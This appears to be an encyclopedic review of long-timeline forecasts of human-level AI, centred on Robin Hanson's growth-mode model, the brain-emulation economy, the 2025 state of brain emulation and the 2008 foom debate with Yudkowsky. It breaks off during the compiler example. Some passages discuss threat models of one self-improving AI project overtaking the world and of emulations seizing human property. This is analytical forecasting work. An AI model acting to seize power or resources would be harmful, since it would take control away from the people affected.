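# Economists who expected slow AI: long timelines to human-level AI from the 2008 FOOM debate to 2026

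## What the long-timeline economists claimed

Since about 2008, a small number of economists, and forecasters who work like economists, have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world economy but will take a long time to do so. They accept that machines could in principle do everything people do. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and the best known of them, has for years estimated that human-level AI is a century or more away. Others who reason similarly have estimated about thirty years.

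Few people expect AI to be both far off and able to overturn the economy. Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, argues that human-level AI is far off but that, once it is here and cheap, the world will change more in five years than it did in the previous three hundred. Most forecasters moved to earlier dates after 2020, and AI still progressed faster than many of them predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. Recent progress counts against the long-timeline view, but it has not tested the large part of that view that concerns what happens after human-level AI arrives.

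### Robin Hanson

In 1983 Hanson was a 25-year-old graduate student in physics, reading about dramatic new demonstrations of AI. He decided that machines must be close to beating people at most kinds of thinking, left university and went to Silicon Valley to work on them. "Needless to say, I was quite wrong," Hanson writes. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Robin D. Hanson*, he worked at Lockheed's AI centre from 1984 to 1989 and then, until 1993, in a group at NASA's Ames research centre that built learning programs on probability theory. (His own account starts a year later, in 1985.)

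In his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson judged that even his own corner of AI had covered only a small part of the distance to human ability in the previous two decades, although the mathematical approach had won over the field in that time. He recalled presenting a paper on probability at the main international AI conference in 1991, when the subject was not yet respectable in AI. A questioner asked how the work could be AI, since it used maths. By 2012, nobody would have asked that.

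Hanson earned a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology in 1997 and became an economist. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he pioneered prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024.

Hanson was an early participant in the debate over whether advanced AI might endanger humanity. He shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thought that one self-improving system might outgrow the rest of the world almost at once, a scenario now known as "foom". Hanson never ruled this out, but he thought Yudkowsky overestimated its probability. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the introduction to a podcast interview, gives Hanson's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff that ends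 the world as below 1%. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) calls himself a "relative skeptic" and says that he was part of the conversation when it was small, but that its members stopped answering him as it grew.

Much of the disagreement was about when to start work. In AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compared early research on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no concrete design to study, and whatever they saved would have bought more later. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought Hanson's distant dates explained a lot of his disagreement with the AI-risk community. That seems right but incomplete. Hanson granted in the interview that if AI might appear suddenly and unpredictably, early work would make sense even with an average date two centuries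 off. His advice to wait therefore depends on AI giving plenty of warning as well as on its arriving late.

### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly every task people do, at least as well. AI Impacts (2014), a research project led by Katja Grace that gathers evidence about the future of AI, uses nearly the same definition and shows how much that definition leaves open.

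One difference between definitions of human-level AI is whether they include cost. A machine that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level if cost doesn't matter, but no employer would rent it. Someone worried about what a hostile machine could do may want a definition that ignores cost, but forecasts of wages or growth need one that includes it. Hanson's growth predictions concern AI "as cheap to rent as human workers". The large surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 also included cost. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. The magazine that asked Hanson for a date required only that a machine match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain,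 and didn't mention cost or manual work.

Defining human-level AI as matching people at every task makes forecasts harder to interpret. Machines are already far better than people at some things and worse at others, so a system that catches up on the last human skill will be well past human level on most of the rest. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may therefore come true before any system strictly qualifies. A forecaster who says "2150" for the last task could be right and still badly mislead someone who wanted to know when machines will do the first nine-tenths of tasks.

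### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, usually given as a median year, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to transforming the world. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, draws much the same distinction. Authors disagree about where takeoff begins and ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, measures it from human-level AI to AI far beyond that, whereas a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy focuses on the period before human level, when AI is still worse than people overall but already has a huge impact.

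Human-level AI could arrive early or late, and either date is logically consistent with slow or fast economic growth afterward. Suppose a company starts selling a machine, in 2035 or in 2150, that will do any job for the wage a person would ask. If law or scarce materials kept the machines few, the world economy might go on doubling about every fifteen years, as it does now, and it would be about 26% larger five years after the launch. If the machines built factories that made more machines, the economy might instead double every three months. That would be twenty doublings in five years, enough to multiply output about a million times if nothing ran out.

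The two answers can still affect each other. If AI becomes useful to researchers well before it reaches human level, it will speed up their work, so a forecaster who expects a long, gradual climb has some reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

Hanson expects human-level AI to arrive late but then to make the economy grow very fast. He observes that a typical factory takes only a few months to produce goods worth as much as the factory cost to build. If factories could make everything that factories need, the economy could already double every few months. But factories also need workers, and the human population takes decades to double. Once factories can make workers too, that limit disappears. He concludes that the economy could then double at least sixty times as fast as today, which gives the three-month doubling time in the example. At that rate it would double twenty times in five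 years, twice as many doublings as he had counted for the whole industrial era in *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. In the same article he explained that he expected this from AI rather than some other invention because wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. Farming, energy, transport and similar sectors each make up a small share, so even a spectacular advance in one of them would add little to the total.

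The argument assumes an open economy and AI that can fill every necessary job. If production still depended on people for a few jobs, those people would again limit how fast it could grow.

Hanson's reputation as a gradualist is confusing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later blog post about the 2008 debate, describes him as expecting an AI revolution spread over decades or centuries, like the Industrial Revolution. His own 2008 post, *Outside View of Singularity*, allows "a few years at most" for the changeover and has the economy doubling every week to month afterwards. The decades fit the period before human-level AI better than the period after it. Hanson did deny that the gains would go to one project. He thought many firms and countries would grow together, rather than an AI in a basement taking over the world.

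### The outside view

Hanson's mistake of 1983 shaped how he forecasts AI. He says impressive AI demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and each time many people took them as a sign that human-level AI was near. Human thinking feels simple to the person doing it, so people underestimate how much of it a machine still lacks. If looking closely at the latest system misleads even researchers, a forecaster might do better to look at how earlier cases turned out.

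Psychologists call this the outside view. Hanson took the term from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who in 1993 contrasted two ways of forecasting a project. A family planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the days for each step and allowing for a late delivery, which is the inside view. Or it can take the outside view, by asking how long the last twenty kitchens in the neighbourhood took and expecting about the same. The outside view usually gives a longer and more accurate answer, because plans leave out most of what goes wrong. In *Outside View of Singularity* Hanson argued that nearly all writing about advanced AI took the inside view, building detailed scenarios in which each step adds error. He also expected his readers to insist that AI was an exception, and advised them to keep "a wary open mind" about that.

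A forecaster taking the outside view predicts from statistics on a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Yudkowsky argued in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that it is hard to decide which reference class AI belongs to. One blogger had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion because he classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by his count, had come true. Hanson classed it with the great accelerations in the history of growth and concluded that another was perhaps overdue. Both were taking the outside view, and Yudkowsky called this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis".

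Hanson has answered that inside and outside views differ by degree, and that what counts is how well grounded a forecaster's categories are. This is fair, but a reader who accepts the outside view still has to choose between Hanson's own reference classes, which give different dates. In the 2008 article he calculated that the next acceleration is already late if the industrial era lasts for about as many doublings as the farming and hunting eras did, and that a comparison with the growth of animal brains puts it around 2075. When he extrapolated from the progress of AI research four years later, he got at least a century and "maybe a great many centuries".

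### The evidence and the people

Hanson and economists with similar views rely on four bodies of evidence. The first is the history of economic growth, in which long periods of steady growth have rarely, but abruptly, given way to much faster growth. The second is the size of past innovations. They find that most progress has come from many small improvements, and conclude that a sudden leap to human-level AI is unlikely. The third is reports from veteran AI researchers, most of whom told Hanson that their subfields had come at most a tenth of the way to human ability in twenty years. The fourth is the share of the world's work and income that goes to machines. Employers and customers still pay far more for human labour than for machines, and by Hanson's account AI's share has long been tiny and has risen very slowly.

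The very late dates come mainly from the researchers' reports. Growth history is more useful for estimating how fast things will change after human-level AI arrives, and the record of innovations for estimating how much warning there will be. Hanson thinks the time to worry about machines displacing people will be when AI's share of income gets large. But that share can lag behind what AI can do, because a machine may be able to do a job for some time before anyone adopts it and pays for its work.

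AI Impacts has been the tradition's record-keeper. It published Hanson's scattered conversations with researchers as the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), noting that a simple extrapolation gave a timeline of more than a century, "in contrast with many other predictions". When the organisation now called Coefficient Giving reviewed AI timelines in 2016, it relied heavily on surveys that Grace had collected. However, it had reservations about how some of them had found their respondents, and gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example.

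Later members made other arguments. Charles I. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, compares the economy to a chain in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future", the Chinese version of a journal article). The weak links are tasks that still need slower humans, and they limit the gains from the tasks machines do quickly. He expects this to delay AI's effects but not prevent them. If AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links, growth in US income per person, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, might pass 5%. That is far slower than doubling every few months, though Jones and Hanson agree on the bottleneck. Jones writes about the pace of change and gives no date for human-level AI. The same is true of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), treats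 AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. Their views are close to this tradition more than part of it.

Economists as a profession do not expect slow AI either. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) profiles Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who switched from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015 and warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Korinek leads research at Anthropic, a major AI company, and Jones took leave from Stanford to join it in June 2026.

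These people differ widely even on dates, so "tradition" describes them only loosely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists a podcast interview with the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "AGI is still 30 years away" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI). Counting from 2025, that would be 2055. Hanson's median is about 2150, almost a century later, and he has said that he is "pretty sure" human-level AI will not arrive in the next thirty years and that he would be happy to bet on it.

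## Growth eras and the brain-emulation economy

More than ten years before he began asking AI researchers how far their field had come, Hanson was forecasting an economy that doubles in weeks. He based the forecast on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper revised in 2000, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million years BC. Three long eras of steady growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before, fit those estimates well. He then asked how fast a fourth era would grow and when it might start.

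### Three economies

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. Economists routinely describe single periods this way, and historians had long divided the past into hunting, farming and industry. As far as Hanson knew, nobody had combined the two by fitting all of history as a series of exponentials, which he called growth modes.

Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of the period they cover, so De Long inferred it from population. People living near subsistence produce about what they need to stay alive, so twice as many people produce roughly twice as much. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates from genetics.

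The table gives his preferred fit. It includes the growth of the largest animal brains, which he added as a possible earlier mode, although this is not economic growth.

| What grows | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
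| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The last row looks wrong, since the world economy doubles about every fifteen years. The 6.3 years comes from the way Hanson joined the modes together. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output in his model is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. When a is large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly. When a is close to zero, the two growth rates blend and the switch takes a very long time. The best-fit value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation was that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and better industry improved farming.

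In this model, industry was still taking over when he wrote and would overtake the old mode only in 2020. The growth rate at that point would be the average of the two modes' rates, or a doubling about every twelve and a half years. The fitted curve is therefore heading toward the 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has ever observed.

Hanson also tried fitting a simple sum of exponentials. This gives industry the familiar doubling time of fifteen years, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and he found that mode hard to interpret. The two versions fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but their forecasts differ considerably.

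### Projecting a fourth economy

Hanson projected the next doubling time by dividing the current one by each earlier speed-up. In the preferred fit, the current doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, and the three speed-ups in the table give 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the other fit starts from fifteen years and its speed-ups vary much more, so its estimates range from under three weeks to four years.

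Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum simplified the numbers. It gave doubling times of a quarter of a million years for foragers, 900 years for farmers and fifteen years for industry, so growth sped up about 250 times and then about 60 times. He concluded that the next economy would double in somewhere from a week to a month. But dividing fifteen years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months. Starting from the 6.3-year figure gives about a week to a month, but the article never mentions that figure. His more recent estimate of "every few months" fits the fifteen-year figure better.

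He estimated the date of the next transition by counting how many times the economy doubles in each era. If the industrial economy lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the preferred fit puts the transition in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for sixteen, as brain growth did, the date is 2072, or 2075 in the article. Even these later dates assume that growth speeds up before then. The article counted ten industrial doublings by 2008, and six more at fifteen years each would end in 2098. Counting doublings slightly differently moved the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120, and the fit with four exponentials gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. These dates span almost two centuries, and three of them had already passed when he wrote.

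Hanson's other statements from the period also differ. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message announcing the result, Hanson (1998) expected a transition within about fifty years and a new doubling time between one month and four years. In an article from the same month, he reasoned from the supply of and demand for investment and put the change roughly a century and a half away. The article's abstract appears in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

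Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for 2000 with what had happened. World output had grown 37-fold. The four-exponential fit gave 35-fold, while the fit he preferred gave only 22-fold because it put the industrial takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its eventual doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years compared with 6.3. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. The similar doubling times show that the fit is stable, but they can't show that the figure is right, because the economy has never doubled in six years.

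His confidence also varied between versions. In the 2000 revision, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of another version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such a change.

### Objections to the pattern

Three economies supply only two jumps in growth rate, or three if the change from growing brains to growing economies counts, and that is too few to show how much such jumps vary. Someone who had seen only the jump to farming and expected the next one to be as large would have overestimated industry's growth rate by a factor of roughly two to four. That isn't bad for such a crude method, but one success isn't enough to show that the method is reliable.

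The ancient data are also sparse. The doubling time for hunters rests on three population figures: about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago, about half a million around 750,000 BC, and about four million people when farming began. These figures roughly fit a steady doubling every 230,000 years, but the population could have crashed and recovered many times between those dates. The geneticists on whom Hanson relied reported only that they could not reject exponential growth.

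Better-known datasets offer less of a check than they seem to. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for the years before 1500 largely to one population atlas from 1978. De Long's series draws on the same atlas through the work of the economist Michael Kremer, so any agreement between the two series may only reflect their shared source. Hanson's model also leaves out swings in output lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which is longer than the industrial era.

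Growth may not be exponential even within that era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence that productivity rises by similar amounts each period rather than by a constant percentage. Productivity is only one source of growth in world output, so the finding doesn't refute Hanson's industrial mode. But if it is right, percentage growth should tend to fall, and the fifteen-year doublings he uses to measure the distance to AI would get longer.

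A more basic complaint is that the pattern has no mechanism. In the 2023 blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic granted that there was a trend but saw no rule that justified extrapolating it. The critic argued that nobody would use the pace of past economic transitions to predict what an enormous nuclear bomb would do to New York. They would first work out the effects of the blast, and only then could they tell whether the trend was relevant. A comment beneath the post, apparently Hanson's, replied that the critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates and had only appealed to uncertainty. That reply works against someone with a rival estimate, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks nobody knows.

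In the growth paper, Hanson suggested that a new way of growing may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. His article *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) is more specific about what held each economy back. Foragers could easily have more children but struggled to find new sources of food. Farmers ran short of good land. Industry runs short of workers, as in his argument about factories. This account seems more useful than the count of doublings because a reader can assess it without trusting prehistoric data. It also identifies what would have to change next, though it gives no date.

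### Copying a brain

If a shortage of workers limits the industrial economy, a faster-growing one needs workers that factories can make. Hanson had described a candidate four years before the growth paper, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt, so computers might match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. In that case, people could copy a working brain.

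He compared this to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is how small parts such as synapses and cells change when signals arrive, and what they send on. Someone with good models of those parts, a scan of every part and connection in one person's brain, and a large enough computer could run a copy of that brain. The copy would respond as that person would, and building it would not require a theory of intelligence. Hanson called such a copy an upload, and later an em. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society made up mostly of them.

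In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that computers and scanners would be good enough in a few decades and that models of brain cells might take longer. He thought copying brains offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century. He expected AI designed by people to take another two to four centuries at the pace reported by the AI researchers he had asked. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that brain emulations, or ems, would arrive "within roughly a century" but said the date wasn't central. He thought ems would come before designed AI even if they took many centuries.

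That order depends on researchers being able to copy a brain while learning little about how it thinks. In the comments on economist Bryan Caplan's 2016 Econlib review of the book, one reader could not imagine anyone emulating a brain without a vastly better understanding of every component. If that is right, the same understanding might help people design AI, perhaps before the first em ran. Hanson has answered a related argument, that access to working ems would speed up AI design. He compares a brain to another programmer's tangled code, and says it is hard to learn how to write your own code from that. The analogy is reasonable, but it concerns how much people would learn after ems arrive, so it doesn't rule out useful discoveries while ems are being developed.

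In the book, Hanson gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being useful, without assuming that ems come first. In a July 2019 post, reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he raised this to 80% and offered to bet at even odds. His new reason was that mental work and the programs that might do it are both very varied. Just as people still walk even though they have cars, brain-like software could keep many jobs alongside designed software once both run on the same cheap hardware. Ems could therefore matter without coming first. The argument assumes that no single team invents a general intelligence that beats everything else at once.

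### Why copying lowers wages and speeds growth

Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and running an em costs $10,000. A lawyer who has become an em can make a copy and borrow to pay for its computer. The copy already knows the law, so it can start work, repay the loan and still think its life worth living. The lawyer can keep making copies as long as the wage exceeds what a copy needs. Even if most ems refuse to copy themselves, one willing lawyer can fill the market and push the wage down toward $10,000. Wages in other professions can fall too, because copies can retrain and spread the cost of training over many further copies.

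Ordinary people could not live on such wages. Hanson expects them to live off investments, since humans would own the land, shares and patents when the em economy began, and these assets would gain value about as fast as the economy grew. People without assets would need help from those who had them.

Caplan doubted that this retirement would be safe on Hanson's own assumptions. Ems think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. If that year held about a hundred em generations, and each had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance that one of them would do so is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40%. Caplan himself thought that in practice employers would select ems for docility and the danger would be slight.

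Copying also ends the shortage of workers that holds growth back. In the standard textbook model, where workers receive two-thirds of income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26% if the number of workers stays fixed, but doubles output if the number of workers doubles too.

The change could be sudden because ems have roughly the same mix of abilities as human workers. Hanson, writing in IEEE Spectrum, compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. So far machines have taken over one patch at a time, often raising the value of the work people still do. Cheap cars, for example, ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists. For ems, the landscape is one wide plateau, so once they cost a little less than people, they can take most jobs.

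To estimate how fast the economy in *The Age of Em* would grow, Hanson began with a 3D printer that can make about half its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took as long, or in about five weeks if the other half took ten times as long. He also used the pattern of past growth eras, and settled on a doubling time of one month.

Caplan, who quotes both arguments, called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He gave fantastic predictions a near-zero initial probability and thought neither argument strong enough to raise it much. He also expected hundreds of bottlenecks, such as planning rules, scarce materials and any crucial job that ems did badly. He would have been amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson had already replied to the first objection in his growth paper, where he observed that a correct forecast of the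 farming or industrial economy would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. Bottlenecks are the harder problem, because a factory full of self-copying printers still needs mines and power stations, and if a power station takes two years to build, the economy will struggle to double every month. Hanson also cites his own growth model there, in which the doubling time falls to about a year (still fifteen times faster than today) or perhaps much less.

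### Turning centuries into months

Hanson expected ems (brain emulations) within about a century and designed AI in two to four centuries. Some readers objected that if ems came first, designed AI would follow within hours, making the em era too short to justify a book. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he answered by measuring the distance to designed AI in doublings of the economy instead of years. He argued that most growth today comes from innovation, so progress in AI should roughly keep pace with growth.

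If the economy doubles every fifteen years, three centuries contain 300 / 15 = 20 doublings. If ems arrive after 150 years, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles every month completes them in ten months. Designed AI then arrives after about 151 years instead of 300. If ems arrive after a hundred years, which is closer to Hanson's own estimate, about thirteen doublings remain and designed AI arrives after about 101 years. His estimate of two to four centuries therefore assumes that growth never speeds up, but he expects that it will.

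In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that ems (brain emulations) would typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, an em would experience over eight centuries in ten months. He also says the em era may last only a year or two.

Other readers proposed that a million copies of the best AI researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, could finish the job in a fraction of a second. Hanson replied that an em's cost rises in proportion to its speed, so a million of these would cost as much as a trillion ordinary ems. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. Research also has diminishing returns. Where economists have measured them, progress seems to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many would produce about ten times the progress.

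The weak step is the link between growth and innovation. In *Brain Emulation Economies* Hanson attributes most early em growth to factories making more ems and machines, which needs little innovation. In the blog post he allows for this by assuming that half of em growth comes from such copying, so that ten doublings' worth of innovation takes twenty doublings, or twenty months, by which time the economy is a million times larger. If four-fifths of growth came from copying, the same innovation would take fifty doublings. Output would have to grow by a factor of about 10^15, and energy or land would surely run out first.

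If the em economy grew more slowly, doubling once a year, the ten doublings would take a decade, which is still far less than 150 years.

| Method | What it dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth eras, compared with hunting and farming | A faster economy, whatever the cause | 1963 to 2075 |
| Growth eras, compared with brain growth | A faster economy, whatever the cause | 2072 to 2162 |
| Hanson's judgement about emulation | The first ems | Within roughly a century |
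| AI researchers' reports, growth unchanged | Designed AI | Two to four centuries |
| Three-century case, with ems after one century | Designed AI | About 101 years |

Hanson's median of 2150 covers human-level AI of any kind, so his long timeline depends on both emulation and designed AI being slow to arrive. When he gave that date, he also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. The date is somewhat later than "roughly a century", but he attached wide uncertainty to it.

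### Brain emulation by 2025

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, the same year as Hanson's magazine article. They define emulation more strictly than Hanson, who wants a copy that behaves like the original person because employers pay for behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, and they call a model that only matches its outputs a simulation.

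Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) kept this distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, their review of progress since the roadmap. They illustrated it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either remember or report that it couldn't.

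The table shows how far the field had come by September 2025. A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons.

| Animal | Connectome | Neurons recorded at once | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Complete, about ten datasets | About 50% | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete for an adult female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
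| Zebrafish larva | Images of the whole brain, proofreading under way | About 80% | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Detailed pieces of cortex |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% | Tiny samples in hospital patients | Human-scale tests with simplified neurons |

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original 1986 worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects roughly $100. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Hanson had supposed that a first em might cost many billions of dollars and still be worth making. A $10 billion budget allows about 12 cents per neuron, some 860 times less than the zebrafish cost. Costs fell about 165-fold in the 39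 years after 1986, and at that rate they would reach 12 cents in the late 2070s.

That date is a crude extrapolation from two prices, and it is only for mapping the brain. Human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva, which would make the date later, but AI is making the tracing much faster, which would make it earlier.

Computing power is no longer the main difficulty in emulating a brain. A simple model of a whole mouse brain needs around 10^14 operations a second, which a single advanced AI chip can supply. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has only 0.288 terabytes. Storage is also a problem, because raw images of a human brain at the required resolution would fill more than two billion terabytes.

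Hanson was right to expect the cell models to take longest. He also wrote in 2008 that there was no reason to think the remaining types of neuron parts would be harder to model than those already done, which now looks optimistic. Electron microscopes show a neuron's shape but few of the molecules that determine how strongly it responds. Researchers can't yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its wiring, and they don't know which biological details an emulation can leave out. Recording living brains would help, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and physical limits make doing so very difficult in mammals.

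Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then applying those findings to mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. In a field that small, a few large funders could change the pace considerably, regardless of the state of the world economy.

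## The 2008 debate over sudden or gradual AI

Hanson's growth forecasts describe the whole world economy speeding up together. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project might instead speed up alone and leave everyone else behind. They replied to each other in posts on Overcoming Bias, where they were the two main authors. According to the Alignment Forum, it became Hanson's personal blog after the discussion site LessWrong opened. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange along with some earlier and later posts.

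Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Yudkowsky thought a foom would take weeks or even hours and leave one AI with technology that people would need decades to develop. Hanson thought there was a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

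### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Many tools help make other tools. A better lathe, for instance, cuts better parts for the next lathe. Occasionally a set of tools improves very quickly because each one strongly helps the others. Hanson thought these bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

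UberTool's managers believe they have found the next such set. They plan to keep the improvements to themselves until their costs are so low that they can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, if they were venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He understood the most powerful invention of his century long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small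 insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

An argument about ems (brain emulations) showed why an economist expects a company like UberTool to trade. Carl Shulman, a guest blogger, suggested that the first project with affordable ems could use them to design better ems. Yudkowsky added that this project would pay less for its researchers than everyone else, so its advantage would keep growing. Hanson replied that they were forgetting opportunity cost. Suppose an em costs $10,000 a year to run and other firms would pay $100,000 a year to rent it. A company that keeps the em for its own research gives up that rent, so the em's work costs it $100,000, the same as it costs anyone else. Hanson argued that if firms gained so much by buying from themselves, they would merge into giant cooperatives, but real conglomerates often do better when their owners break them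 up.

Shulman answered that a company selling its technology might lose control of the secret behind it, which could be worth far more than the rent. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies keep their source code private and sell services instead. That reply partly helps Hanson, since a company selling services is still trading with the world. But it also shows that Hanson's point about the opportunity cost of using your own ems leaves open how long a company can stay ahead.

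Hanson approached that question by listing conditions that make the winner's lead larger or smaller. Leaks shrink the lead because rivals can copy what gets out, and shared standards make the leaks more useful to them. Trade also shrinks it, because firms that buy from one another share in one another's gains. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

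### Improvement that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky wrote that a computer might have made Engelbart's engineers 10% better at some problems, but people still had to do most of the work of improving computers. The outcome might have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

Yudkowsky distinguished between the things in history that made improvements and the things that were improved. Natural selection produced brains, but brains hardly changed how natural selection works. People then used their brains to develop science and technology, but this didn't change the brain's design. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would be improving the thing that makes the improvements, which he called recursive self-improvement.

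He compared it to reinvesting interest. Take a $100 bond that pays 10% a year. If the owner spends the interest, total interest after t years is

y = m · t

where m is $10, so fifty years bring in $500. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the investment grows in proportion to its own size:

dy/dt = m · y

Here m is the interest rate, and after fifty years the $100 has become about $11,700. Yudkowsky argued that knowledge and technology already compound roughly like this while human brains stay the same, and that improving the brains as well might make growth faster than exponential. One equation he offered was dy/dt = y². Starting from 1, y doubles after half a unit of time, again after another quarter and again after another eighth, and becomes infinite at time 1. He didn't think such equations could describe a real AI, and he noted that with weak enough returns the process would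 be slow.

The difference between the cases is easier to see in his example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose a programmer runs it on itself and it becomes 20% faster. It can now search for more improvements in the same time, and gains another 4%, then 0.8%, and so on. The total is

20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 20% / (1 − 0.2) = 25%

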